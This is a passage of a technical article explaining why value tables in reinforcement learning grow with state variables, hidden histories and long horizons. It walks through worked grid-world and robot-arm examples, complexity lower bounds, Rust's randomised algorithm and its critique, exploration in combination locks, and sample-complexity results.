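# The curses of dimensionality and history in tabular reinforcement learning, and how function approximation addresses them

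## Value tables and the three ways they grow

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent, such as a program or a robot, can learn to act well by trial and error, without being told which actions are right. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. The simplest methods keep a table with one number for every situation the agent can meet, and correct those numbers one at a time. These tabular methods work well on small problems. On large ones, the table becomes too big to store, let alone fill with good numbers, so researchers replace it with a formula that has far fewer adjustable parameters, an approach called function approximation.

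Two of the reasons tables grow have names. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state, which the mathematician Richard Bellman named the curse of dimensionality in 1957. When an agent cannot see the state, the number of possible pasts it may have to tell apart also grows exponentially, and this is called the curse of history. Long tasks cause a further difficulty that is easy to confuse with the curse of history, but a long task hardly enlarges the table if the agent can see the state.

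### States, rewards and values

*Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) uses a five-by-five grid world in which three cells are walls. The agent starts in the top left corner and can move up, down, left or right. Reaching the goal in the bottom right corner gives a reward of +10 and ends the episode, and every other move gives a reward of −1. In this example, the *state* is the cell the agent occupies and the *action* is the move. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random.

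The agent maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₖ is the reward k steps from now. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1, and it usually makes a later reward count for less than the same reward now. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) defines a *Markov decision process* (MDP) by five items: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a, s′), and γ.

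The definition requires the Markov property, which means that the current state and action are enough to predict the next state and reward without the earlier history. Whether this holds depends on what the designer includes in the state. In Bista's example, it fails for a robot that treats its current camera image as the state, because the robot can have different velocities in two identical images, and the same action then leads to different places.

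The *value function* V(s) is the expected discounted total of future rewards from state s under some policy. The *Q-function* Q(s, a) is the same total when the agent first takes action a in s and follows the policy afterwards. Under the best possible policy these become V⋆ and Q⋆, and Q⋆ satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

Q⋆(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [ R(s, a, s′) + γ · maxₐ′ Q⋆(s′, a′) ]

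In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. The equation replaces a sum over all future rewards with a condition that links each state to the states that can follow it. An agent that has Q⋆ needs nothing else to act well, since the best action in any state is the one with the largest entry.

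With γ = 0.95, the grid world is simple enough to solve by hand, working backwards from the goal. From a cell next to the goal, the best move is worth 10. One cell further away, it is worth −1 + 0.95 × 10 = 8.5, and one further still, −1 + 0.95 × 8.5 = 7.075. From the starting corner, eight moves from the goal, it is worth about 0.95.

### One update changes one entry

Working backwards requires the transition probabilities and the rewards. An agent that lacks them can still learn Q⋆ from experience, and the best-known method for this is Q-learning. In its basic form, as François-Lavet and colleagues describe it, the method keeps a lookup table with one entry for every state-action pair. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, the agent makes this correction:

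Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The step size α sets how far the old entry moves towards the target r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′). The target is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, with one observed transition in place of the average and the table's current entries in place of the true values.

Suppose that learning is under way with Bista's settings, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.95. The agent stands in the bottom row, two cells to the left of the goal, and moves right. The entry for this cell and this move is 2.0. In the cell where the agent arrives, the four entries are 3, 4, 1 and 8, so the largest is 8. Then:

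- The target is −1 + 0.95 × 8 = 6.6.
- The error is 6.6 − 2.0 = 4.6.
- The new entry is 2.0 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 2.46.

The agent can move from 21 cells and has four moves in each, so the table has 84 entries. The update changes only one of them. One of the other 83 is for moving down from the cell two above the goal. That cell is the mirror image of the one just visited, and the entry's correct value is also 8.5, but the agent has to go there and learn it separately. This independence is the strength of a table, because correcting one entry can never spoil another, but it is also why the size of the table matters so much.

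This step is also an example of *bootstrapping*, because the agent corrected one estimate towards a target that contains another estimate, the 8. If the 8 is wrong, part of the error carries over into the 2.46. The agent could instead wait until the episode ends and use the total reward that followed. That avoids the carried-over error, but the totals vary a good deal between episodes.

### More variables multiply the states

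Suppose the grid world's agent has a battery with ten charge levels. The agent must act differently when the charge is low, so the state must include the charge level, and the 21 cells become 210 states. A door that can be open or shut doubles the count to 420. Each new variable multiplies the number of states by the number of values it can take, so n variables with k values each give kⁿ states. Continuous variables such as position or speed must first be divided into intervals, which creates other problems.

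Value tables for realistic problems quickly become unmanageably large. Bista's running example is the control of drones that serve as flying radio stations. The state has seven components: the drones' positions, their battery levels, the users' positions, channel conditions, latency, queues and interference. Allowing just ten levels for each component, which is very coarse for the positions of several drones, gives ten million states. The action has four components (movement, choice of users, bandwidth and power). With five options for each, there are 625 actions, and the Q-table has more than six billion entries. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, and a computer that updated a million of them per second would need about three million years to update each one once.

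*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) gives the running time of exact planning in a known MDP as order K⁴, where K bounds the number of states, the number of actions and the number of time steps. The exponent is four because the method sums over all possible next states for every action, in every state, at every time step. This running time is polynomial in the number of states. The difficulty comes from K, which is exponential in the number of variables, rather than from the algorithm. When the agent has to learn, a bigger table requires more experience as well as more memory, because Q-learning is guaranteed to converge only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

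A designer can shrink the table by leaving variables out. Without the battery level, the drone problem has a tenth of the states. But then two situations that require different actions look the same, and the Markov property fails.

### Hidden states multiply the histories

In many problems the agent never sees the full state. A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) is an MDP whose state is hidden. After each step the agent receives only an observation, whose probabilities depend on the state. Dobson and colleagues give the example of deciding when to feed a baby. Hunger is the hidden state, and the parent has to infer it from fussiness and the time since the last feed.

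The latest observation, such as fussiness, may fit several states, and earlier observations and actions help to tell them apart. The agent therefore acts on its *history*, the sequence of all its actions and observations so far. A policy then assigns an action to every history, and a tabular method needs an entry for each one.

The count is simple. Every step adds one action and one observation, so it multiplies the number of histories by the number of actions times the number of observations. *Active Inference and Reinforcement Learning* (2022) writes the total after t steps as |Ω| × (|Ω| × |A|)ᵗ, where |Ω| is the number of possible observations and |A| the number of actions. (The first factor is for an observation before the first move. Dobson and colleagues start without one, which removes that factor and changes nothing important.)

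Suppose the agent in the original grid world can no longer see which cell it is in and has only an unreliable one-bit sensor that signals whether a wall or the edge of the grid is adjacent. With two observations and four actions, there are up to 2 × 8ᵗ histories after t moves. The shortest route to the goal takes eight moves, after which there can be more than 33 million histories, although the grid still has the same few cells.

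A deterministic policy chooses an action for each history separately, so the number of such policies is |A| raised to the number of histories, which grows doubly exponentially with the horizon. *Deep Belief Markov Models for POMDP Inference* (2025) describes the curse of history as exponential growth of the policy space with the horizon, which, taken literally, understates the growth. The length of a single policy written out as a table does grow exponentially. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) makes this point, noting that an optimal policy could take exponential space even to describe.

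The number of states does not appear in the formula for histories, and Pineau, Gordon and Thrun observe in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (2011) that the two curses "often act independently". The computation needed for planning can grow exponentially with the horizon even when there are only a few states, and a problem with very many states may have only a few histories that matter. A remedy for one curse may therefore not help with the other. For example, a planner can replace the history with a belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states, but the space of beliefs has almost as many dimensions as there are states.

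### Long horizons lengthen the chain

When the agent can see the state, a longer task enlarges the table very little. The best action may depend on how much time is left, since an agent with two moves remaining should not set out for a goal eight moves away. But Dobson and colleagues note that the planner in an MDP can ignore how the agent reached its present state and still choose optimally from that state and the time step. A task of H steps therefore needs at most H copies of the table. If the task has no fixed end and the agent discounts future rewards, one copy is enough, because the rewards it can expect from a given state are the same whenever it arrives there.

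The grid world shows how far apart the two cases are:

| Steps t | State visible: pairs of cell and time | State hidden: possible histories after t steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 16 |
| 4 | 84 | 8,192 |
| 8 | 168 | 33,554,432 |
| 16 | 336 | about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ |

Long tasks are still hard because a chain of updates must connect an action to its distant consequences. Suppose the grid world's table starts with zeros and the agent repeats the same eight-move route to the goal, making one Q-learning update per move. On the first walk, the +10 affects only the entry for the last move. On the second, it can also affect the entry for the move before that. It cannot affect the starting cell until the eighth walk, and a substantial effect takes longer because each update moves an entry only a tenth of the way to its target.

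For discounted tasks, the natural measure of length is the *discount horizon*, 1/(1−γ), which is the discounted sum of a reward of 1 at every step. It is also roughly the number of future steps that matter, which is 20 for γ = 0.95 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The weight of rewards falls gradually, so a reward 20 steps away still has about 36% of its weight when γ = 0.95. François-Lavet and colleagues point out that applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to a whole table is a contraction, which means that each such sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Cutting the error to a tenth may take 45 sweeps with γ = 0.95 and 230 with γ = 0.99, on a table of the same size.

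Errors also propagate along this chain. Suppose every target has an added error of 0.1. Each entry's error is then 0.1 plus 0.95 times its successor's error. In a task that never ends, the error converges to 2, the solution of e = 0.1 + 0.95e. With γ = 0.99, it converges to 10. This growth in error, or in the data needed to limit it, is called the curse of horizon, and more memory does not reduce it.

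### A formula in place of the table

*Learning the Target Network in Function Space* (2024) gives the usual reason for abandoning the table: when there are many states, learning a separate number for each is undesirable. Function approximation instead computes the values from a formula with parameters θ, which all states share. In the grid world, the formula could be V(s) ≈ θ₀ − θ₁d, where d is the number of moves from s to the goal. Two parameters then replace 21 state values. A visit to the cell on the left of the goal also corrects the estimate for its mirror image above the goal, and for every other cell, including those the agent has never entered. This generalisation makes very large problems approachable, but the values are no longer exact. The true values fall by 1.5 from the first cell to the second, by 1.425 to the third, and by less and less after that. They do not lie on a straight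 line, so even the best choice of θ₀ and θ₁ leaves some cells wrong by 0.2. The error is small because someone already knew that distance to the goal was the right thing to measure. With a worse formula, the error can be large, no amount of experience removes it, and a correction that improves the estimate for one state can worsen it for another.

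## Grids over continuous states, from 1957

Positions, angles and speeds are continuous, so a tabular method must first divide them into a grid. In the 1950s, using a grid was the natural way to apply dynamic programming to them, which solves the Bellman equation by sweeping over all states when the transition probabilities are known. The phrase "curse of dimensionality" appears in the preface to Bellman's *Dynamic Programming* (1957). In *Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality*, Rust (1997) knew of no earlier use but was not certain that Bellman had coined it.

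The first obstacle was memory. The IBM 704, one of the largest scientific computers on sale in 1957, could hold at most 32,768 numbers in its core memory. A grid with 32 levels for each of three variables fills that exactly, leaving no room for the program. In *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming*, Bellman and Dreyfus (1959) tried to trade extra computing time, which was expensive, for extra memory, "which does not exist". By 1962, only a few years after the curse was first described, they were recommending that polynomials replace the table as a promising way around it.

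### Twelve variables for one robot arm

The state of a robot arm with six joints must include six angular velocities as well as six angles to satisfy the Markov property. If each of the twelve variables has k bins, the grid has k¹² cells. The table below gives the size of V, at eight bytes per entry, for joints that can turn a full circle.

| Bins per variable | Width of an angle bin | Cells | Memory |
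|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 4,096 | 33 kilobytes |
| 3 | 120° | 531,441 | 4.3 megabytes |
| 10 | 36° | 10¹² | 8 terabytes |
| 20 | 18° | 4.1 × 10¹⁵ | 33 petabytes |
| 100 | 3.6° | 10²⁴ | 8 trillion terabytes |

The IBM 704 could have stored only the first of these tables. The ten-bin table's 8 terabytes now fit on a single disk, but its 36-degree bins are far too wide to control an arm precisely. Using twenty bins per dimension makes the table 2¹² = 4,096 times larger, and the bins are still 18 degrees wide. A Q-table also stores a separate value for each action in each state. With only three torque settings per joint, there are 3⁶ = 729 actions, so the ten-bin table grows from 8 terabytes to nearly 6 petabytes.

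Computing time grows faster than memory. Rawat and Rust (2026) state in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that one full sweep takes on the order of |A| × |S|² operations, where |S| is the number of states. For the ten-bin arm this is about 7 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take 23 years on a machine that performs 10¹⁸ per second. A real arm reaches only a few neighbouring cells in one step, so a planner can skip almost all pairs of cells, but it still has to visit 10¹² cells.

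### How the spacing sets the error

A grid gives useful answers only if nearby states behave alike. A *Lipschitz condition* is the usual way to make this precise. A function f is Lipschitz with constant K if |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K · |x − x′| for every pair of points x and x′, so it never rises or falls more steeply than K.

Suppose the state is a single number between 0 and 1, the reward function has K = 1, and the grid has ten cells. The reward anywhere in a cell differs from the reward at the cell's centre by at most 0.05. Over the discount horizon, these errors can add up to 1 when γ = 0.95 and to 5 when γ = 0.99. To keep the total error from this source below ε, the grid spacing must shrink in proportion to (1−γ)ε.

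Errors in the transition probabilities can be worse. On a grid with spacing h, rounding the state can shift a probability of order h to the wrong next states. The values of the right and wrong states can differ by an amount of order 1/(1−γ) if a bad start lasts forever. Because the error recurs at every step, the total can reach order h/(1−γ)², so keeping it below ε requires a spacing proportional to (1−γ)²ε.

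One of the two factors disappears if the problem satisfies a *mixing condition*, meaning that the distributions of the next state overlap somewhat, whatever the current state and action. The effect of the starting point then fades quickly, so the values of any two states differ by at most a fixed amount, however close γ is to 1. Chow and Tsitsiklis (1988), in *An Optimal Multigrid Algorithm for Continuous State Discrete Time Stochastic Control*, use such a condition to show that the error of a grid solution is at most a constant times the spacing divided by 1−γ.

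A longer discount horizon does not change the size of the grid world's table, but with continuous states it requires a finer grid and therefore a larger table. Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 requires spacing that is five times finer in every dimension under the mixing condition, and 25 times finer without it.

### The adversary in the unsampled cells

Chow and Tsitsiklis (1989) proved in *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming* that, for smooth problems in general, no deterministic method can improve on the grid by more than a constant factor in the number of facts it has to look up.

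In their setting, the state x is a point in the n-dimensional unit cube and the action u is a point in the m-dimensional unit cube. Each step has a cost g(x, u) instead of a reward, so the agent minimises instead of maximising. The next state y has density P(y | x, u). Both functions are Lipschitz. The algorithm is given this fact but not the functions themselves, and it gets information about them by querying an *oracle*. A query is a triple (y, x, u), for which the oracle returns the exact values of g(x, u) and P(y | x, u). The algorithm may use earlier answers to choose each query. For every problem in the class, it must return a value function within ε of the true one at every state.

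The proof imagines an adversary who waits to see which queries the algorithm makes and then changes the problem where it did not look:

1. The algorithm starts on a featureless problem. The next state is uniformly distributed over the cube whatever the agent does, and the cost of a step is the first coordinate of the state, x₁. The true value is x₁ + γ/(2(1−γ)), because every later step costs ½ on average.
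2. The adversary divides the space of triples into small cubes of side δ. There are 1/δ²ⁿ⁺ᵐ of them. Suppose the algorithm makes at most a quarter as many queries. Then for at least half of the grid positions x there is an action u for which at least half of the cells for y contain no query.
3. In those empty cells the adversary alters the transition density. It adds a small pyramid where y is a cheap state and subtracts one where y is an expensive state. The sides of the pyramids are shallow enough to respect the Lipschitz condition, and equal numbers of additions and subtractions keep the total probability at 1.
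4. Each pyramid has a height of order δ and a base of volume δⁿ, and there are about 1/δⁿ of them for each such x. An agent that picks the right action therefore shifts a probability of order δ from expensive states to cheap ones. Repeated over the discount horizon, this saves an amount of order δ/(1−γ).
5. The old problem and the new one give identical answers to every query, so the algorithm returns the same function for both. If the true values differ by more than 2ε, that function is wrong by more than ε on at least one of them.

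A correct algorithm must therefore make enough queries to force δ down to the order of (1−γ)ε. The number of queries is then at least a constant times

1 / ((1−γ)ε)²ⁿ⁺ᵐ

The exponent counts the dimensions of a query: n for the current state, n for the next state and m for the action.

The featureless problem satisfies the mixing condition. When Chow and Tsitsiklis drop that condition, the bound rises to 1/((1−γ)²ε)²ⁿ⁺ᵐ. Their second construction starts with two regions that the agent can never leave. Every step costs 1 in the first region and nothing in the second. The adversary then opens a hidden leak from the first to the second, with a probability of order δ per step. Escaping saves the agent up to 1/(1−γ), and it has about 1/(1−γ) steps in which to escape, so the value functions with and without the leak differ by an amount of order δ/(1−γ)².

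In both cases, ordinary grids need at most a constant times this many queries, so the bounds are tight. To limit the arithmetic, which the query count leaves out, Chow and Tsitsiklis use a *multigrid* method, which makes a few sweeps on a coarse grid, copies the result to a grid with half the spacing, and repeats. Under the mixing condition, the method's total work also matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. Without that condition, it is within a factor of about 1/(1−γ) of the lower bound.

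For the arm with continuous torques, n = 12 and m = 6, so the exponent is 30. The theorem assumes smooth transition densities, so the arm's movements must include some noise. Halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by 2³⁰, or about a billion. Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies it by 5³⁰ ≈ 9 × 10²⁰ with mixing and by 25³⁰ ≈ 9 × 10⁴¹ without. These factors describe only how the bound grows. The theorem's constants depend on n and m, and the theorem does not give the number of queries for any particular arm.

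The bounds were established for value functions, but control requires a good policy, which an agent can have without knowing the values accurately. Adding the same constant to every value, for example, changes no decision. A short remark in the 1989 paper extended the bounds to policies, on the grounds that a near-optimal policy determines the value function to within ε. But computing a policy's value takes further queries. Chow and Tsitsiklis (2007), in *Errata “The Complexity of Dynamic Programming”*, accept that the remark's argument is not sufficient, but judge the claim itself "most likely to be true".

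### What the bound rules out

The theorem applies whether the algorithm stores a grid, fits polynomials, trains a neural network or does anything else between queries. Any deterministic algorithm that gets its information from the oracle fails on some smooth problem unless it makes exponentially many queries.

Random choices weaken the adversary, who can no longer know in advance which cells will stay empty, but they do not remove the curse when actions are continuous. Rust points to a result that Yudin and Nemirovsky proved in the 1970s about finding the maximum of a function of many variables. This problem is an MDP with a single state and γ = 0, so only the immediate reward counts. The reward can be flat except for one small bump. If the bump covers a tenth of the range in each of m dimensions, it fills 10⁻ᵐ of the space, and a random search has to try about 10ᵐ actions to hit it. A cleverer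 algorithm would not help, because actions outside the bump give no clue to its position.

So no method, neural or otherwise, does well on every smooth problem, and any method that does well on a large problem must use structure that the worst cases lack. Rust gives two examples of such structure. If the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus noise, and the costs are quadratic, a planner can solve the problem in polynomial time with matrix algebra. If the function to minimise is convex, the number of evaluations grows only linearly with the dimension. Chow and Tsitsiklis expect a smaller exponent when the higher derivatives of the cost and transition functions are also bounded. The later approximation theorems for neural networks also require stronger assumptions than a Lipschitz condition.

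How an algorithm accesses the problem also matters. The oracle returns probability densities at points the algorithm chooses, whereas a simulator samples next states according to their probability. Sparse sampling uses such a simulator to plan without covering the state space.

### Random points in place of a grid

Rust's own proposal exploits a different structure, a finite set of actions. Many decisions that economists study have this structure, such as when to replace a machine, retire or accept a job. The state can still have d continuous dimensions, but a planner can find the best action by comparing a short list. The remaining hard task is averaging the value of the next state over a d-dimensional space.

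Randomness is known to help in estimating the mean of a function over a cube. If one averages the function's values at N random points, the typical error falls as 1/√N, whatever the dimension d, so quadrupling the number of points halves the error. A deterministic rule that must work for every function with r derivatives needs on the order of (1/ε)^(d/r) evaluations to reach error ε.

Rust's algorithm starts by drawing N points s₁, …, s_N uniformly from the cube and then keeps them fixed. It replaces the right-hand side of the Bellman equation with a *random Bellman operator*:

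(Γ_N V)(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ · Σₖ wₖ(s, a) · V(sₖ) ], where wₖ(s, a) = p(sₖ | s, a) / Σⱼ p(sⱼ | s, a)

Here p is the transition density. The weights wₖ add up to 1, so the N points form an ordinary finite MDP in which the agent moves from one sampled point to another. Repeated sweeps solve it, and each sweep takes |A| × N² operations.

The formula also gives a value for any state outside the sample, using only the values at the N points and the density of moving from the new state to each of them. Rust calls this property self-approximation, and his proof depends on it. The alternative is to fit a surface through the N values, but approximating a general function of d variables suffers from the curse even when the algorithm may use randomness. Keane and Wolpin published a random algorithm for the same class of problems in 1994, with encouraging numerical results, but Rust argues that it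 is still subject to the curse because it includes such a fitting step.

Bounding the largest error over all states is harder than bounding the error of one average, but Rust shows that the expected largest error is at most proportional to d/√N. Reaching accuracy ε therefore takes a number of points proportional to d²/ε². Each sweep takes N² operations, so the total grows as d⁴/ε⁴. The deterministic bound for the same problems grows as 1/((1−γ)²ε)²ᵈ. With d = 12, halving ε multiplies Rust's total by 16 and the deterministic bound by 2²⁴, or about 17 million. However, Rust's accuracy holds on average over the random draws, and an unlucky sample can give a larger error.

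Rust concluded from this that randomisation breaks the curse for problems with finitely many actions. His proof holds the steepness and height of the transition density constant as d grows, but he notes that the result still holds if they grow polynomially with d. Much of the later dispute is about how restrictive this condition is.

### Needles in the haystack

In *A Comparison of Policy Iteration Methods*, Rust (1997) tested the method against four deterministic choices of points. In theory, the error for a fixed, well-behaved problem falls as N^(−1/d) with a uniform grid, as N^(−1/2) with random points, and as (log N)ᵈ/N with Sobol' and Tezuka points, two deterministic sequences that fill the cube more evenly than random points do. These results don't contradict the 1989 theorem, which concerns the worst problem for each method rather than a fixed one.

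The tests had only one or two dimensions, so they could show little about the curse. In one test, two people look for jobs, and the state is a pair of wage offers between 0 and 200. Someone who accepts an offer keeps almost exactly that wage, so the transition density is a narrow spike. Rust widened it slightly to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. With 1,600 points, the largest errors in the value function were 300 for the uniform grid, 212 for the random points and 152 for the Sobol' points. But the uniform grid did not need the widening, and its largest error fell to 50 without it. The random points also gave the worst decisions, with the wrong action at 11.2% of the sampled states.

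Rust called this difficulty the *needle in the haystack problem*. If no sampled point lies under the spike in the transition density, the average leaves out the states that the agent will reach. The weights in the random Bellman operator still add up to 1, but they fall on the nearest sampled points, which may be far away.

In the job problem, nearly all of the spike lies within 4 units of its centre in each direction, which is 8 units out of 200, or 4% of the range. In two dimensions that is 0.16% of the square, so on average two or three of 1,600 random points fall under the spike. In twelve dimensions, a spike of the same relative width covers 0.04¹² of the cube, and it would take about 6 × 10¹⁶ random points to expect one under it.

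*A Comment on “Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality”* (Bray, 2022) shows that this is normal, and that Rust's algorithm avoids it only in a narrow class of problems. Roughly, only log(d) of the d state variables in these problems can depend meaningfully on past states and actions. The rest must behave like fresh random noise at every step.

A simplified case explains the logarithm. Suppose the current state and action confine each variable's next value to one half of its range. A random point falls in the correct half for all d variables with probability 2⁻ᵈ, which is one in 4,096 for d = 12 and about one in a billion for d = 30. If only log₂(d) variables behave this way and the others are uniform noise, the probability is 2^(−log₂ d) = 1/d, so a sample whose size grows polynomially with d contains plenty of useful points.

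Bray's proof generalizes this by using relative entropy to measure how far each variable's distribution is from uniform. The sum of these entropies across the variables cannot exceed the logarithm of the transition density's maximum. If that maximum grows only polynomially with d, the sum is of order log(d), so at most about log(d) variables can differ noticeably from uniform noise. Replacing any of the others with actual noise barely changes the value function.

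A sharper peak does not avoid the limit. The region where the density exceeds N² has a volume of at most 1/N², so N random points will almost certainly miss it. The algorithm then returns the same answer as it would without the peak, much as the deterministic algorithms could not detect the adversary's pyramids. *Rust's Algorithm Under a General Sampling Density* (Bray, 2021) extends the limit to any fixed sampling density, in which case most variables must follow that density instead of the uniform one.

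The robot arm is very far from this class, because over a short step its twelve next values depend almost entirely on its present angles, velocities and torques. A job search in which every rejected offer leads to an independent new one is much closer, at least until the searcher accepts an offer. Bray's conclusion also has some numerical support from a 2021 study he cites, in which Kristensen and colleagues found that the variance of Rust's method rises dramatically with the number of state variables.

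Rust's theorem still holds, but Bray finds that its proof needs the bound on the transition density, which Rust had introduced for notational convenience. Under suitable conditions, Bray proves a slightly more general version. He also proves a version with simpler conditions, in which the computed values are accurate at all but a tiny fraction of states. Both results concern growth as d increases, so the method may still work well on a particular problem with a handful of variables and a smooth density. The limit applies to Rust's algorithm, but not necessarily to other algorithms that use random numbers.

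In August 2026, Rawat and Rust described the curse as unavoidable in the worst case, quoting the 1989 bound in its mixing form. They wrote that it may be possible to break it for subclasses with special structure, such as problems with finitely many actions, but that the general applicability of randomisation "remains debated", citing Bray. Mathematically, there is little left to debate about this algorithm. It needs a state that depends only weakly on its past, as well as finitely many actions. The open question is how many problems of practical interest come close to meeting that first condition. I expect very few physical systems like the arm do.

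## Learning a table from experience, from 1989

Planning with grids or random sample points requires access to transition probabilities. In his 1989 doctoral thesis, Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning, the one-entry-at-a-time update from the grid world example, which needs only the transitions that the agent experiences. Three years later, Watkins and Peter Dayan published a proof that the table converges to Q⋆. The agent can act at random while learning the values of the best policy. This is an example of *off-policy learning*, which means learning about one policy from data that another produced.

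The proof requires the step size to shrink at a suitable rate, for example as 1/n on the n-th visit to an entry. These steps add up to infinity, so the agent can correct any initial error. The sum of their squares is finite, so random fluctuations average out. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often. If it stops visiting an entry, that entry's error remains and can spread to other entries. In practice a finite number of visits is enough, but even the first visit to an entry can take a very long time.

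### A lock with forty entries

A *combination lock* is a row of H states with two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent to the next state, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent gets a reward only for taking the correct action in the last state. The correct action can differ from state to state, and the agent has to find out which it is.

An agent that acts at random makes H right moves in a row with probability 2^(−H). With H = 20, that is one attempt in 1,048,576. Attempts last two moves on average, so the expected wait for the first reward is about 2.1 million moves. With H = 40, it is about 2.2 trillion. Neither the number of variables nor the number of histories causes this wait, since the Q-table for the 20-state lock has only 40 entries and the agent sees its state at every step.

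Q-learning does not shorten the wait for the first reward. If the table starts with zeros, every target before that reward is also zero, so no entry changes. After the first success, updates carry the reward's value back one state at a time, as in the grid world, which takes about as many attempts again.

A small reward for wrong actions makes success even less likely. Suppose each wrong action earns 0.01, and the agent takes the action its table rates highest 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. Once it has tried the wrong action in a state, it soon prefers that action there and takes the right one with probability 0.05. When this is true of all 20 states, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.05²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶.

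The remedy is to seek out untried actions deliberately. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh's E3 algorithm, from 1998, tracks which states the agent has sampled well and plans routes through them to those it hasn't. R-max, which Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published a few years later, explores through optimism. It plans as if every insufficiently tried action led to the largest possible reward forever. The agent then either collects a near-optimal reward or tries an action it knows too little about and learns from it.

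On the lock, each failed attempt by an R-max agent ends with a wrong action it had never tried before, and there are only 20 wrong actions, one in each state. Trying the one in state k takes at most k moves, so the agent needs at most 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 moves to rule them all out and 20 more to reach the goal. The total is at most 230 moves instead of 2.1 million, and it grows with H² instead of 2^H.

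When outcomes are random, one try per action is too few, so R-max uses an estimate only after a fixed number of visits. Later algorithms replace this threshold with a bonus added to each estimated value, and the bonus shrinks as visits accumulate. In every version, the amount of experience needed is polynomial in the number of states and actions and in the horizon. The lock remains a standard test of exploration, and a 2025 experiment used it to test neural networks.

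### How many samples a table needs

A simulator removes the exploration problem. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001) uses the term *generative model* for a program that takes any state and action and returns a reward and a randomly drawn next state. A learner with a generative model of the lock can learn it by querying each of the 40 state-action pairs once. When outcomes are random, the learner must repeat queries to average out the randomness, and for tables theorists know precisely how many queries this takes.

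The simplest method is the *plug-in* approach. The learner draws n next states for every pair, uses the observed frequencies as transition probabilities, and solves the resulting MDP. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, proved that such a learner can estimate Q⋆ to within ε everywhere, with probability at least 1 − δ, from a total number of samples of order

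SA · log(SA/δ) / ((1−γ)³ε²)

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The factor SA is there because each entry needs its own samples. The 1/ε² is the usual price of averaging. The logarithm covers the risk that at least one of the SA estimates is unlucky.

The number of samples needed grows as the cube of the horizon because values cannot swing across their full range at every step. With γ = 0.99, the discount horizon is 100 steps and values lie between 0 and 100. The total reward of a whole run has a variance of at most about 100², which is the sum of what the individual steps contribute. Spread over 100 steps, each contributes about 100, so the typical swing is 10. The average of n sampled next-state values then has an error of about 10/√n, which adds up to 1,000/√n over 100 steps, and n = 10⁶, the cube of the horizon, is enough to bring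 this down to about 1. If values could swing by 100 at every step, the accumulated error would be 10,000/√n, and n would have to be 10⁸, the fourth power of the horizon.

So at γ = 0.99, learning values to within 1% of their range takes on the order of a million samples per entry, or 84 million for a table the size of the grid world's. Proven guarantees require more samples. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (Zurek and Chen, 2026) gives an explicit constant of 37² = 1,369, and its bound comes to about 14 billion samples per entry when a 5% chance of failure is allowed. This bound is not a forecast, since researchers make little effort to keep constants small in proofs of this kind.

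Settling the bound took until November 2026. Azar and colleagues published a version in 2013 that covered policies as well as values, but only for ε up to order √(1/((1−γ)S)). For the robot arm's ten-bin grid, with its 10¹² states, that means an accuracy of about 0.00001 on a scale of 100. Several groups widened the range, and Zurek and Chen prove a bound of the same order for the plain plug-in method at every useful accuracy. They also report gaps in the 2013 proof that no algorithm can do better, and prove a matching lower bound for learners that decide in advance how many samples to draw for each pair. For learners that choose as they go, a 2020 lower bound by Feng and co-authors has log(1/δ) in place of log(SA/δ), so the logarithmic factor is still unsettled but the cubic one is not.

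Q-learning itself does not reach this optimum. According to *Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2024), the number of samples it needs is proportional to 1/(1−γ)⁴, which is 100 times the optimum at γ = 0.99. A variant called variance-reduced Q-learning brings this down to the optimal 1/(1−γ)³. It occasionally uses a large batch of samples to compute accurate targets for a fixed reference table. Between these batches, it estimates only the small changes relative to that table.

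None of this helps when there are many variables, because the bound is proportional to SA. The arm's ten-bin Q-table has 7 × 10¹⁴ entries, so a million samples for each would make 7 × 10²⁰. Lu and colleagues reduce this number for problems that *factor*, meaning that the next value of each variable depends on only a few others. Suppose each of the arm's twelve variables depended on itself, one other variable and one of the torques. The learner would then have to estimate twelve small tables of 10 × 10 × 3 = 300 rows each, or 3,600 rows in all. If the reward splits up similarly, the number of samples depends on the sum of the small tables' sizes, and in favourable cases on the size of the largest one alone. Their method also works, with some error, on problems that factor only approximately. A real arm does not factor well, since moving one joint affects the others. Needing fewer samples also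 does not make the computation easy, because planning in factored MDPs remains provably very hard even when the model is known, according to the lecture notes in RL Theory's *Value Iteration and Our First Lower Bound*.

### Whether long horizons need more episodes

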